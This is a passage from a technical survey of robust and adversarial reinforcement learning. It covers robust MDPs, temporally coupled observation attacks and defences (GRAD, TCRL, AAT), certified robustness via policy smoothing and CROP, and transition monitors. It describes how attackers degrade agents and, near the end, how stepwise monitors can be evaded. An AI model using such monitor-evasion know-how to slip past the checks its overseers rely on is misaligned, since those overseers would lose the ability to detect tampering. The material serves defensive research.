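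Step-by-step planning can also give too low a value when the set is rectangular. Wang and colleagues consider three types of agent and the same three types of adversary: those that use the whole history, those that use the current state and the time, and those that use only the current state. They examine all nine pairings in four settings, which differ in the shape of the set and in whether the agent may randomise. The robust Bellman equation gives the best guaranteed return in all but five of the 36 cases.

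The equation always holds if the adversary can use at least as much information as the agent. It also holds for every pairing if the set is sa-rectangular, or if the set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and the agent may randomise. The failures occur when the agent can learn something about the adversary during the run.

In their simplest counterexample, a robot starts in a room with two doors. One leads to a good room, where it earns 1, and the other leads to a bad room, where it loses 1. From either room it returns to the start, where it earns nothing. The designer does not know which door leads to which room, but the layout never changes.

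Suppose the robot picks the first door with probability x. If that door leads to the good room, the average reward in the next room is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1. If it leads to the bad room, the average is 1 − 2x. At least one of these is 0 or less, so the most the robot can guarantee is 0, which it gets by tossing a coin. The robust Bellman equation therefore gives the starting room a value of 0.

A robot with memory can do better by tossing the coin only once. If it reaches the good room, it uses the same door from then on. Otherwise it switches to the other door permanently. Its average reward at step 1 is 0, but it earns 1 at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on, whichever layout is real. Its return is

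γ³ + γ⁵ + γ⁷ + … = γ³/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, this is about 3.84. The equation gives a lower value because it lets the adversary choose a new layout on every visit, so the robot cannot benefit from experience. Wang and colleagues show that the equation's answer never exceeds the best guaranteed return, so errors of this kind are always pessimistic.

If the set were convex, it would also contain every mixture of the two layouts, and the adversary could choose one where each door leads to the good room half the time. The robot would then have nothing to learn, and 0 would be correct.

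Sometimes an agent needs to keep track of only the time step. In another of their examples, there are two actions and two possible sets of transition probabilities. Action 1 keeps the agent in the starting state under the first set and always moves it to another state under the second. An agent that takes action 1 and is still in the starting state at the next step can therefore rule out the second set and switch to the action that works better under the first. With a discount of 0.8, this plan guarantees a return of 1.2, while the equation gives 1.

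Wang and colleagues propose a policy for agents that use the whole history and face a fixed adversary. The policy explores, estimates the transition probabilities and then acts on those estimates. Its performance approaches the best possible as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because later rewards then count for more and the reward lost while exploring at the start matters less.

An attacker can exploit a policy like this if the environment is not fixed. Suppose the attacker swaps the two doors once, just after the robot's first visit. The robot in the first example would then walk into the bad room every time, for a return of −3.84. Tossing a coin on every visit would still give it 0. Before using a learning policy for defence, the designer needs good reason to believe that an attacker cannot change the part of the environment the policy has learned, or the policy needs a way to notice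 the change and relearn.

### Why not use the real set?

A defence could instead give the planner the real set, with all the links between states, but this can make even simple questions very hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof that finding the worst return of a single fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets.

The proof uses a map of one-way streets. A walker starts at home and earns 1 every time it is there. The adversary sets the probability of each turn at every junction and tries to keep the walker away from home. Its choices at different junctions are linked, because the probabilities of all the turns leading into a junction must add up to 1, as must those of all the turns leading out.

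With this restriction, the average time between visits home is at most n, the number of junctions, so the walker's return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reduce the return to this bound only if some route visits every junction once before returning home. Deciding whether a map has such a route is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so calculating the worst return is at least as hard.

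Without the restriction on incoming turns, the set would be rectangular, and the adversary could, for example, send the walker round a loop that never passes home. Value iteration would find the worst case quickly, but the real street network might not permit it.

Links between states also cause some of the same problems as observation attacks. The best policy may need memory, and it may depend on how likely the agent is to start in each state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent that always starts in the second of two states should always choose the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should choose that action only half the time in the second state.

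Some sets with links between states are easier to handle. One approach limits the number of states whose probabilities can differ from the expected ones. If disturbances can spoil only two legs of a drone's ten-leg route, the designer can count on the other eight, while a rectangular set would allow all ten to fail. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2023) instead build the transition probabilities of all states from a smaller number of uncertain factors, an approach that allows efficient calculation of robust policies.

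A third option is to limit how quickly the disturbance can change. Zouitine and colleagues proposed such a model in 2024, the time-constrained robust MDP. In the drone example, suppose the probability of a west wind can change by at most 0.1 between the two legs. If it is p on the way out, it can be at most p + 0.1 on the way back. The drone's total is then at least p + 1 − (p + 0.1) = 0.9, so the drone is a better choice than the van.

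If the agent can see the current disturbance, adding it to the state makes step-by-step planning possible again:

V(s, p) = maxₐ min over p′ with |p′ − p| ≤ L of [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′; p′) V(s′, p′) ]

L is the largest change in one step, and T(s, a, s′; p′) is the transition probability when the disturbance is p′. This is the same kind of repair as adding past actions to the state when observations are delayed, and it also increases the number of states. If the planner divides the range of wind conditions into 100 levels, it has 100 times as many states. If the agent cannot see the wind, it has to estimate the wind from the history.

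### When the state is hidden too

A robust POMDP combines uncertain transition probabilities with a hidden state. The agent needs a belief about the state, but updating that belief requires the transition probabilities, which the designer does not know.

After its first move, the robot in the row of four cells has a belief of 0.10 that it is in cell 1 if its chance of moving the wrong way is 0.1, and a belief of 0.30 if that chance is 0.3. A robot that knows only that the chance is 0.1 or 0.3 has to keep both beliefs, each with its own transition probabilities. If it picks the worst case afresh at each step, it may combine a belief that assumes a chance of 0.1 with a prediction that assumes 0.3.

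A designer can instead leave the hidden variable out of the model and, as Wang and colleagues suggest, let a history-dependent adversary represent it. This avoids the belief calculation, but it lets the adversary do many things that the hidden variable could not.

### Attacks that change slowly

The same issue comes up when an attacker tampers with observations or actions. In an SA-MDP, the attacker can choose any false observation in the perturbation set at each step, regardless of what it showed before. It could make a robot appear to lean hard left at one step and hard right at the next.

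Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit. If pₜ is the difference between the true and false observations at step t, a temporally coupled perturbation must satisfy both of these conditions at every step:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε

‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

The first limits the size of the perturbation and the second limits how much it can change between steps. They define coupled attacks on actions in the same way. Their experiments mostly set ε̄ to one fifth of ε. At that ratio, if a sensor reading can be wrong by up to 0.05, the attacker can change the error by only 0.01 per step, so going from +0.05 to −0.05 takes ten steps. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect, because two perturbations of size at most ε cannot differ by more than 2ε.

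A constant error satisfies the second limit however small ε̄ is, and Sun and Zheng's set of possible states cannot detect this kind of error. Liang and colleagues also argue that a steady push in one direction can make it harder for a robot to balance than alternating left and right pushes.

To plan the best coupled attack on a memoryless agent, an attacker must track both the true state and its own last perturbation. For the simulated robot Ant, this means tracking 222 numbers, compared with 111 for an attacker without the second limit.

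### Training against a population of attackers

Liang and colleagues' defence, GRAD, treats training as a game between an agent and an attacker. It adapts an existing method for large games called policy space response oracles. Unlike ATLA, which trains the agent against one attacker at a time, it keeps earlier policies on both sides:

1. Start with a few agent policies and a few attackers. Play every agent against every attacker and record the average rewards in a table.
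2. Find an equilibrium for this table, which gives a probability for each agent policy and each attacker.
3. Train a new agent policy against attackers drawn according to those probabilities, and add it to the collection.
4. Train a new attacker against agent policies drawn in the same way, while enforcing both limits on its perturbations, and add it too.
5. Fill in the missing entries in the table, find the new equilibrium and repeat from step 3.

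The result is a set of agent policies, each with a probability. Suppose one policy braces a robot against pushes from the left and another against pushes from the right. Each earns 10 against the push it braces against and 2 against the other. An agent that trains only against the latest attacker could switch between the two policies forever. In equilibrium it uses each policy half the time, which earns an average of 6 against either push.

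That average may not hold against an attacker with memory. If the agent picks one policy at the start and keeps it for the whole run, the attacker might work out which one from the robot's movements. The attacker could then push from the other side and reduce the reward towards 2.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium in tasks with a fixed number of steps and a finite set of actions. The proof does not cover their experiments, which use robots with continuous actions. The underlying method can also take exponentially long in the worst case.

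GRAD was tested on five simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). For each defence, ten agents were trained, and new attackers were then trained from scratch against the agent with median robustness. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. One baseline was a version of alternating training that also used a coupled attacker, which suggests that GRAD's lead was not due only to training against this type of attack.

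GRAD also did well against other attacks. On Humanoid, it beat the baselines by 17% under ordinary attacks on actions and by 40% under coupled ones. When the attacker could change both observations and actions within the coupling limit, GRAD led by at least 10% on every robot and by 30% on several. It also performed better than two defences designed for action errors when random actions replaced up to 20% of its own, although it had not been trained under those conditions. Without an attack, its reward was similar to that of the baselines.

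### Do earlier defences fail against coupled attacks?

Liang and colleagues conclude that earlier defences are too conservative and "can fail to perform a good defense" against coupled attacks. This is easy to misread. Every coupled attack is also a permitted attack under the first limit alone, so the best possible attacks must satisfy

lowest reward over all attacks within ε ≤ lowest reward over coupled attacks within ε

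If a defence scores lower in an experiment under coupled attacks, the search for ordinary attacks must have missed one at least as damaging, so the earlier test overestimated the defence. The lower score cannot disprove a proven guarantee against all attacks within ε, because such a guarantee already covers coupled attacks. Zhang and colleagues' bound for smooth policies, for instance, applies to them unchanged.

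The team's own experiments provide good evidence that weak searches are the explanation. The coupled attack worked well with ε̄ at 0.02 against WocaR-PPO, a defence that estimates the worst case without training an attacker, but it became weaker when the team raised ε̄. Raising ε̄ gives the attacker more options, which could never weaken a perfect attacker. Liang and colleagues present the narrower search as an advantage, because it can help a learning attacker find a strong attack sooner.

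Coupled attacks are therefore a useful test for any defence, including those that claim to resist all attacks within ε. A fair evaluation would try both coupled and uncoupled attacks and report the defence's lower score, since neither search is guaranteed to find the worst attack.

Conservatism is a separate complaint, and it can be valid, since a defence that prepares for impossible reversals, as in the drone example, may choose an unnecessarily cautious policy. But if such caution had greatly lowered the earlier defences' reward in these experiments, GRAD would probably have earned clearly more than they did without an attack, and its reward was only comparable. Its lead under attack could come from a better training method as much as from a more realistic model of the attacker.

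### Coupled attacks on safety

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must maximise its reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. A robot might earn reward for speed and incur a cost whenever it crosses a boundary. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method to protect such agents from coupled attacks on their observations.

Their coupling limit changes over time:

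ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

The number α is between 0 and 1. The limit grows after every perturbation, so an attack that starts slowly can become more abrupt and may eventually stop being coupled. If the limit starts at ε/5, α is 0.1 and the attacker always uses perturbations of size ε, the limit reaches 2ε after 18 steps and no longer restricts the attack.

TCRL has two parts. The first estimates the worst safety cost that an attacker could cause:

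Q(s, a) = expected value of [ c(s, a) + γ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and Ω(s′) contains every action that the agent might take in state s′ if its observation were wrong by up to ε. Training then keeps this estimate below the safety threshold. (The loss function in the paper has a minimum where this equation has a maximum. That would estimate the cost with a helpful attacker, so it is probably a misprint.)

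Although Xu and colleagues designed the method for coupled attacks, this equation lets the attacker choose afresh at each step, because it doesn't include the previous perturbation. The exact solution would therefore be an upper limit on the damage a coupled attack can do, but it could be much too high. The trained network only estimates that solution, so it doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

The second part is meant to stop an attacker from learning patterns in the agent's rewards. One constraint keeps the correlation between rewards at nearby steps low. Another limits how quickly the entropy of recent rewards, a measure of their spread, can change.

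The experiments cover two simulated robots, a ball and a car, with two tasks each. The table compares TCRL with the baseline trained against an attacker designed to maximise cost. "Coupled" is Xu and colleagues' own attack, which is designed to raise the cost and lower the reward. "Max-cost" is an attack without a coupling limit. Lower costs are better.

| Task | Baseline, coupled | TCRL, coupled | Baseline, max-cost | TCRL, max-cost |
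|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.32 | 3.84 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball-Run | 29.32 | 1.56 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Car-Circle | 2.80 | 2.38 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Car-Run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

TCRL had a lower cost than the baseline in every task under the coupled attack, but a higher cost in every task under the max-cost attack. The baseline had an advantage under the max-cost attack because it had trained against that attacker. When each method is judged by the attack that damaged it more, TCRL was safer in both ball tasks and the baseline was safer in both car tasks.

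Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduces the safety cost by up to 190.77 times. That figure compares TCRL's cost of 0.18 in Car-Run with 34.52 for a baseline trained only on random noise. The best baseline in that task had a cost of 0.36, and both its cost and TCRL's varied by more than 0.2 between runs. The two large reductions in the ball tasks are better evidence for the method.

In all four tasks, TCRL earned more reward under the coupled attack than without it, for example 900 instead of 760 in Car-Run. The paper attributes this to TCRL's caution, which lowers its reward somewhat in normal conditions and helps it under attack. But an attacker can always leave the observations alone, so one that aimed only to lower the reward should never raise it. This attacker also aimed to raise the cost, and did so in every task, so it may have allowed a higher reward to achieve a higher cost. The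 higher rewards are therefore weak evidence of how well TCRL would protect its reward from a strong attacker.

### Attacks that use their own history

An attacker can also take its earlier perturbations into account without any limit on how quickly they change. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called AAT, which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to generate each perturbation from past states, actions and perturbations. The transformer processes stretches of history of different lengths so that the attack can respond to recent events and also follow a longer plan.

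To decide which perturbations to imitate, AAT estimates the advantage A of each one in its training data, meaning how much more effective it was than usual in that state. It then reduces extreme estimates:

Ã = A/(1 + λ|A|)

With λ = 1, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5 and an advantage of 9 becomes 0.9. This makes the attack less likely to rely on a perturbation whose advantage it has badly overestimated. During an attack, AAT predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a perturbation to match. This takes only one pass through the network, while some older attacks run a search at every step.

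He and colleagues call these perturbations "time-correlated". They limit the size of each perturbation but not how much the perturbation can change between steps, so AAT can reverse it completely from one step to the next. AAT is therefore not a temporally coupled attack in the sense used by Liang and colleagues.

In the Atari game Breakout, AAT reduced the score of a PPO agent from 427 to 6.9 when the attacker had full knowledge of the agent. The best earlier attack reduced it to 34.3. When the attacker had to practise on a substitute agent, AAT reduced the score to 20.2 and the best earlier attack reduced it to 48.2. Against a deep Q-learning agent that the attacker knew fully, however, an older attack was slightly more effective, reducing the score to 6.4 compared with 6.6 for AAT. Overall, He and colleagues report an improvement of about 3% over earlier attacks that learn from reward.

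They also attacked Pong agents that had one of three defences. Without an attack, these agents scored between 18 and 21. Each pair below gives the score under the most damaging older attack, then the score under AAT. A3C and TRPO are two more algorithms for training agents.

| Defence | Deep Q-learning | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −4.7 / −10.2 | −6.8 / −8.2 | −7.4 / −12.1 | −5.5 / −8.0 |
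| SA-MDP smoothness | −2.3 / −8.2 | −3.4 / −1.5 | −8.1 / −9.5 | −3.5 / −3.2 |
| Game-based defence | −9.6 / −9.7 | −7.4 / −4.2 | −7.2 / −9.7 | −7.9 / −7.3 |

AAT did more damage than older attacks in eight of the twelve cases, including all four with adversarial training. Older attacks did more in the other four, though several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. All three defences lost to at least one attack with every type of agent. Simple gradient attacks left most scores above 16, so a designer who had tested only against those would have badly overestimated the defences.

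It is less clear that AAT's use of history explains its success. In theory, an attacker with a separate limit at each step needs no memory against a memoryless agent. If the agent uses a frame stack, the attacker might benefit from remembering the false frames still in it, but should not need anything older. AAT also differs from the older attacks in its network and training method, and either difference could make it better at finding strong perturbations. To isolate the effect of history, one could train the same network with and without access to past perturbations, then compare the two versions against both memoryless and recurrent agents.

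## Do robustness certificates hold without the Markov property?

A defence that survives every attack in an experiment may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proved lower bound on performance under every attack within a stated budget. When the environment is non-Markovian, some certificates become meaningless or their proofs fail, but the certificate from policy smoothing, a method from 2021, remains meaningful and its proof still holds.

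### One action or the whole run

The simplest certificates cover a single decision. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the smoothness penalty, also proved for some states that no permitted false observation could change the agent's action. If such a proof succeeds at every step, an attack cannot change any action, so it cannot change the reward. Like the argument for smooth policies, this reasoning does not depend on the Markov property.

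If the proof succeeds at 99 steps of a 100-step game, the attacker may still be able to change the action at the remaining step and send the agent into a state that the original run never visited. The proofs for later steps concern the original run, so they no longer apply. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a guarantee on the total reward then becomes either empty or impractical to compute. Two possible actions at each of 20 failed steps already produce more than a million runs to check.

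Certification fails at many steps, and many of these failures don't matter. The certified radius is the largest change to the observation that provably leaves the agent's action the same. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured this radius at each step of Pong. It rose quickly as the ball approached the agent's paddle and collapsed after the opponent missed the ball. When no action makes much difference, the two best actions have almost the same value, and a tiny change to the observation can reverse their order. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) recorded the smallest gap between these two values in 10,000 games of Cartpole, a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The smallest gap was 0 for agents trained with ordinary noise and at most 0.0002 for agents trained to widen the gap.

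Another kind of one-step certificate covers the network's value estimates. CARRL, a defence by Lütjens and colleagues, computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value under attack and picks the action with the highest bound. Kumar and colleagues note that this kind of guarantee applies to the network's estimate, not the reward the agent receives. The difference matters more in a non-Markovian environment. In the cue example, a memoryless robot at the door values pressing the button at 0. A proof that tampering cannot change this estimate would be correct, but the robot would still earn −1 whenever it pressed after a blue cue.

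### Smoothing a single input

Policy smoothing builds on randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019 for image classifiers. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times and picks the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the classifier gives the right label with probability p under this noise. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance B, the probability of the right label is still at least

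Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The noisy versions of the original image form a round cloud, and the attack moves the whole cloud by B. The defender knows only that the classifier is right on a fraction p of the original cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst classifier that fits this description has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre. The attack moves the centre closer to this boundary by B, which gives the formula.

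The proof for single images does not cover an agent that makes a series of decisions. The agent's first action can reveal something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose its next change. For example, it might raise the second reading by 1 if the first noise was positive and lower it by 1 otherwise. The pair of attacked readings then no longer forms a round cloud with a new centre, because half the cloud has moved one way and half the other.

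### How policy smoothing works

Kumar and colleagues keep the defence simple. At each step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to its new observation and acts on the result. It uses only one noisy copy per decision, so it runs almost as fast as before. The attacker has a budget for the whole run:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … ) ≤ B

Here εᵢ is the attacker's change to the observation at step i. The attacker can divide this budget between steps however it likes. The proof goes as follows:

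1. Divide the process into two systems. System A contains the environment and the agent, and in each round it produces a record of the current state, the observation and the previous action. System B contains the attacker and the noise, and it replies with an offset ηᵢ = εᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the noise. The attacker knows all earlier records and offsets and the current record, but not the current noise.
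2. Choose a yes-or-no question about the whole run, such as whether the total reward reaches a threshold. Let p be the probability of a yes without an attacker.
3. Replace the attacker with a deterministic one. Whenever an attacker chooses at random, at least one of its options does as much harm as the average, so it can always pick that option.
4. Move the budget to the start of the run. Once everything before the last two changes is known, those changes shift the remaining noise by a known distance. In the worst case, only the length of this shift matters, not its direction, so the attacker could make the whole shift in the earlier of the two steps. Repeating this argument moves the entire budget to the first number in the first observation. Kumar and colleagues call this result the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma.
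5. Only one Gaussian shifted by B is left, so the formula for single images applies to the whole run:

Pr(yes under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Using the entire attack budget on the first observation is usually a poor attack on a real agent. Step 4 shows only that no attacker can push the probability below what this attack achieves in the worst possible environment.

### Why the proof does not need the Markov property

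System A can use everything that has happened so far when it produces its next record. The environment may therefore depend on its whole past, and the agent may have a memory of any kind. To compare runs with and without an attack, the proof uses the ratio of their probabilities. Each probability contains factors for how system A responds to the history. These factors are the same in both cases, so they cancel:

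Pr(run with attack) / Pr(run without attack) = Πᵢ N(ηᵢ − εᵢ) / N(ηᵢ)

N is the probability density of the noise. The ratio contains no terms that describe the environment. Kumar and colleagues state that neither system has to be Markovian.

Suppose the robot with the cue and the door has a sensor that reads +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the robot adds noise with σ = 1. It remembers whether the noisy reading was positive and presses the button if it was. It makes the right decision with probability 0.84 and earns 0.34 on average, compared with 0.5 without noise. Against an attacker with a total budget of 0.5, the formula guarantees the right decision with probability Φ(1 − 0.5), or 0.69, and an average reward of at least 0.19. A memoryless robot earns 0. The attacker would need a budget of 2 to swap the cue completely, which would lower the guaranteed average to −0.34.

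The bound also holds for longer memories. Suppose a robot averages 100 readings of the same quantity, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and an attacker adds a constant error of 0.05σ to each. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.1σ but leaves the error at 0.05σ, so the error is half as large as the noise. The attacker's total budget is 0.05σ × √100 = 0.5σ, which is also half the noise in a single reading. The budget therefore accounts for small errors that build up in memory, and for temporally coupled attacks.

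The bound is also the best possible without further information. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game in which the agent earns the reward only if the first number it observes is below a threshold. A one-step game has the Markov property, so assuming that property would not tighten the bound.

The proof requires the attacker to act only through the observations. If the attacker also changes the wind or wears out a machine, the environment's factors no longer cancel. The defender must also estimate p from independent test runs under the conditions the agent will face. That can be difficult in systems that violate the Markov property. If a machine wears out from one run to the next or an opponent keeps learning, 10,000 past runs may give the wrong p for the next one.

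### How much tampering does the budget allow?

Suppose the agent reaches a reward threshold with probability 0.9 and the attack budget is half the noise level. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guarantee is Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or about 0.78. The table shows the guarantee for larger budgets and for a more reliable agent.

| Total attack budget | Agent succeeds 90% of the time | Agent succeeds 99% of the time |
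|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 78% | 97% |
| σ | 61% | 91% |
| 2σ | 24% | 63% |
| 3σ | 4% | 25% |

These budgets cover the whole run. An attacker that spreads 0.5σ evenly over 1,000 steps can change each observation by only 0.5σ/√1,000, or about 0.016σ. If it changed every observation by 0.5σ, its total budget would be 15.8σ and the guarantee would be practically zero. More noise would raise the guarantee for a given p, but it also makes the agent's task harder, which lowers p.

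Certified budgets for images allow only small changes. In the Atari game Freeway, Wang and colleagues report certified rewards for budgets of up to 102 over the whole game, measured as a Euclidean norm. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so turning a single black pixel white would exceed the budget. The attacker could instead change 10,404 pixels by one grey level each, fewer than there are in one and a half frames of 84 × 84 pixels. A certificate of this kind protects against faint distortions, but not against SHIFT's realistic false images.

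Frame stacks complicate how the attack budget is counted. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the attacker can change each frame only once, when it first arrives. The attacker's distortion and the agent's noise then stay with the frame until it leaves the stack. In a five-frame stack, one distorted frame can influence five decisions but counts against the budget once. Counting it once is reasonable if the attacker controls a sensor but cannot reach the agent's memory. If the attacker could rewrite stored frames, the agent would need fresh noise on the whole stack at each step, and repeating the same distortion five times would use √5, or about 2.2, times as much budget.

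Stacking frames can make a one-step certificate too weak. If the attacker may change each frame by up to ε, a stack of four frames can differ from the true stack by ε√4 = 2ε. A proof that covers changes of only up to ε in the network's input does not cover this attack, because the input is the whole stack.

### Experiments with policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks, running each smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes and computing bounds at 95% confidence.

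| Task | Frames used | Length in steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 (also tested with 1) | up to 200 | 1 per step survived |
| Pong, one round | 4 | about 100 | 1 for a win |
| Freeway | 4 | 250 | game score |
| Mountain Car | 5 | up to 999 | 1 for reaching the goal |

When the reward is only 0 or 1, the formula bounds the average directly. For other rewards, one can apply it to each possible threshold and add up the results. Suppose an agent can score 0, 10 or 20, and it scores at least 10 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.6. Its average is 15. With a budget of 0.5σ, the two probabilities fall to at least 0.78 and 0.40, so the average is at least 11.8.

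In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. The attacker saved its budget for steps where a wrong action would do the most harm. It reduced the smoothed agents' reward by much less than the certificates allowed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were too conservative or the attack too weak. An undefended Cartpole agent with five frames was much more vulnerable than one with a single frame, perhaps because it had 20 input numbers instead of four. One frame already gives the complete state in Cartpole, so the extra frames were unnecessary.

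The Atari games in these experiments sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. Without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, as Kaplowitz and colleagues found in part of Freeway. The repeats also make the odds of what comes next depend on the previous action as well as the screen and the current action, so these games violate the Markov property slightly.

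The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. Each round depends only weakly on earlier ones, so a false observation usually affects only one goal. But the certificate has to allow for environments where one false observation could ruin all future rewards. If an attacker needs a budget of σ to win one round, it needs √25 × σ = 5σ to win 25, and at that budget the guarantee is almost worthless. The certificate still holds, but it doesn't account for the rounds being nearly independent.

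### What CROP assumes

CROP provides three certificates for agents that choose actions by their Q-values. Unlike policy smoothing, all three limit the attacker to a change of ε at each step.

The one-step certificate averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the certified radius is

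r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Values of 0.6 and 0.4 give a radius of about 0.25σ, while 0.52 and 0.50 give only 0.025σ. The formula describes the network and does not depend on how the environment behaves. But averaging is slow, and with 10,000 noisy copies the calculation for one step took 2 to 9 seconds.

A second certificate adds noise throughout the run and bounds the average return or a chosen percentile of it. Wu and colleagues consider the bound on the average too loose for practical use. They also warn that the method does not work against an attacker that adapts to earlier noise, because their proof assumes the whole sequence is fixed in advance. Policy smoothing removes this restriction for the percentile bound. Changes of at most ε at each of H steps have a total size of at most ε√H, and substituting this into Kumar and colleagues' formula gives the same bound against an adaptive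 attacker.

CROP's third certificate searches a tree of possible runs. It starts with the run without an attack, uses the certified radii to find every other action the attacker could cause, and follows each one to the end of the game. The lowest return it finds is the guarantee. For some agents in Freeway, the guarantee matched the reward under a real attack over a wide range of ε. The tree search works against adaptive attackers, so *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is too broad in describing CROP as able to handle only non-adaptive ones.

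The search assumes that the environment is deterministic and starts from one known state. It takes exponential time in the worst case, and the experiments took from a few hours to five days. Confidence in the result also falls as the tree grows. If each proof has a 0.1% chance of error and the attacker could act in 500 states, the chance that all the proofs are correct is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 61%.

Hidden variables can make this certificate false. To save time, the search reuses results when two branches reach the same state. If the two branches only look the same, they may have different futures, and the search may miss the worse one. The designer could avoid this by treating every history separately and making the simulator restore hidden variables when it returns to an earlier step, but the tree would then be much larger. The certificate also requires a deterministic game with a known start,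 and in such games the agent may hardly need its observations.

### Newer certificates

Recent work has mostly raised the guaranteed reward or extended the guarantee to other attacks and goals. In CAMP, one network learns to play in the usual way from noisy observations, and a second learns to copy the first one's actions while keeping a wide gap between the two highest Q-values. In five-frame Cartpole with σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1. It also roughly doubled training time in most environments, for example from 12.7 to 27.9 GPU hours in Pong.

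CAMP's training assumes that the agent sees the full state and chooses from a limited list of actions. The certificate comes from policy smoothing, so it remains valid even if the agent doesn't see the full state. Hidden variables could still make the Q-values misleading and lead the agent to prefer a bad action by a wide margin. The agent would then earn a low reward in the test runs, and the certified reward would also be low.

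*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* replaces the threshold-by-threshold calculation with an optimisation problem that bounds the average reward directly. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) state in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* that this method also covers other ways of measuring an attack, such as counting how many input numbers the attacker changes.

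Li and colleagues extend the approach to designers who want to avoid bad runs as well as earn a high average. They measure performance by

(1/β) × log E[exp(β × return)], with β below 0

A policy that always earns 10 and one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability both average 10, but with β = −0.1 the first is worth 10 and the second 5.7. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large attack budgets, but too much made the agent overcautious and lowered them. Li and colleagues study an MDP with a fixed number of steps and a policy that uses only the current observation. Their method, like policy smoothing, compares the probabilities of whole runs, so it may extend to environments with memory, but that would need a separate proof.

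A certificate can also cover tampering with training data. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that changing a few records has little effect on the probabilities of the possible trained policies. If the total reward is bounded, its average cannot change much either. This last step does not require the Markov property, but the guarantee covers only corrupted training data, not false observations given to the trained agent.

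For recurrent policies, Kumar and colleagues' theorem already provides a valid certificate, as long as the noise enters with each new observation and the attacker cannot alter the memory directly. But their experiments and CAMP's used networks with no memory beyond a frame stack. The reward that can be certified for a recurrent policy depends on how well the policy performs with noisy observations. A network that learns to average out the noise could tolerate a larger σ and have a better guarantee, while one that stores each noisy reading without correcting for the noise might do worse than a network that uses a frame stack.

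## Can a monitor that checks one step at a time detect an attack?

Certificates cover only attacks within a stated budget, and for images those budgets are tiny. A monitor, which needs no such budget, looks for signs of an attack so that the agent can stop, switch to a safer controller or call for help. But many monitors check one step at a time, and an attacker can evade them by making each step look normal.

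### How a transition monitor works

A transition monitor compares what happens with what a model of the environment predicts:

1. Before deployment, the designer trains a model on runs without an attack. The model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. During use, the monitor measures the distance between each prediction and the observation that arrives. This distance is called the residual.
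3. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The designer sets the threshold on further clean runs to keep false alarms rare.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, built a one-step monitor from a small neural network and set its threshold to flag about 3% of clean runs. In four simulated tasks, it detected 96% to 100% of runs under a strong SA-MDP attack. The attack chose false observations for the harm they would do, regardless of whether they followed from earlier ones. In one task, a cart appeared to jump sideways in a way no real cart could.

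Hidden variables make a monitor that checks one step at a time much weaker. As the cue-and-door example showed, a one-step check misses the swapped cue if it predicts an alarm after half of all presses. That prediction depends on the training data. A robot that remembers a true cue presses only after red and never sets off the alarm, so a one-step model trained on that robot's clean runs would detect the attack. However, the model would also report attacks that hadn't happened if the designer later changed the policy.

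### Attacks that look like normal operation

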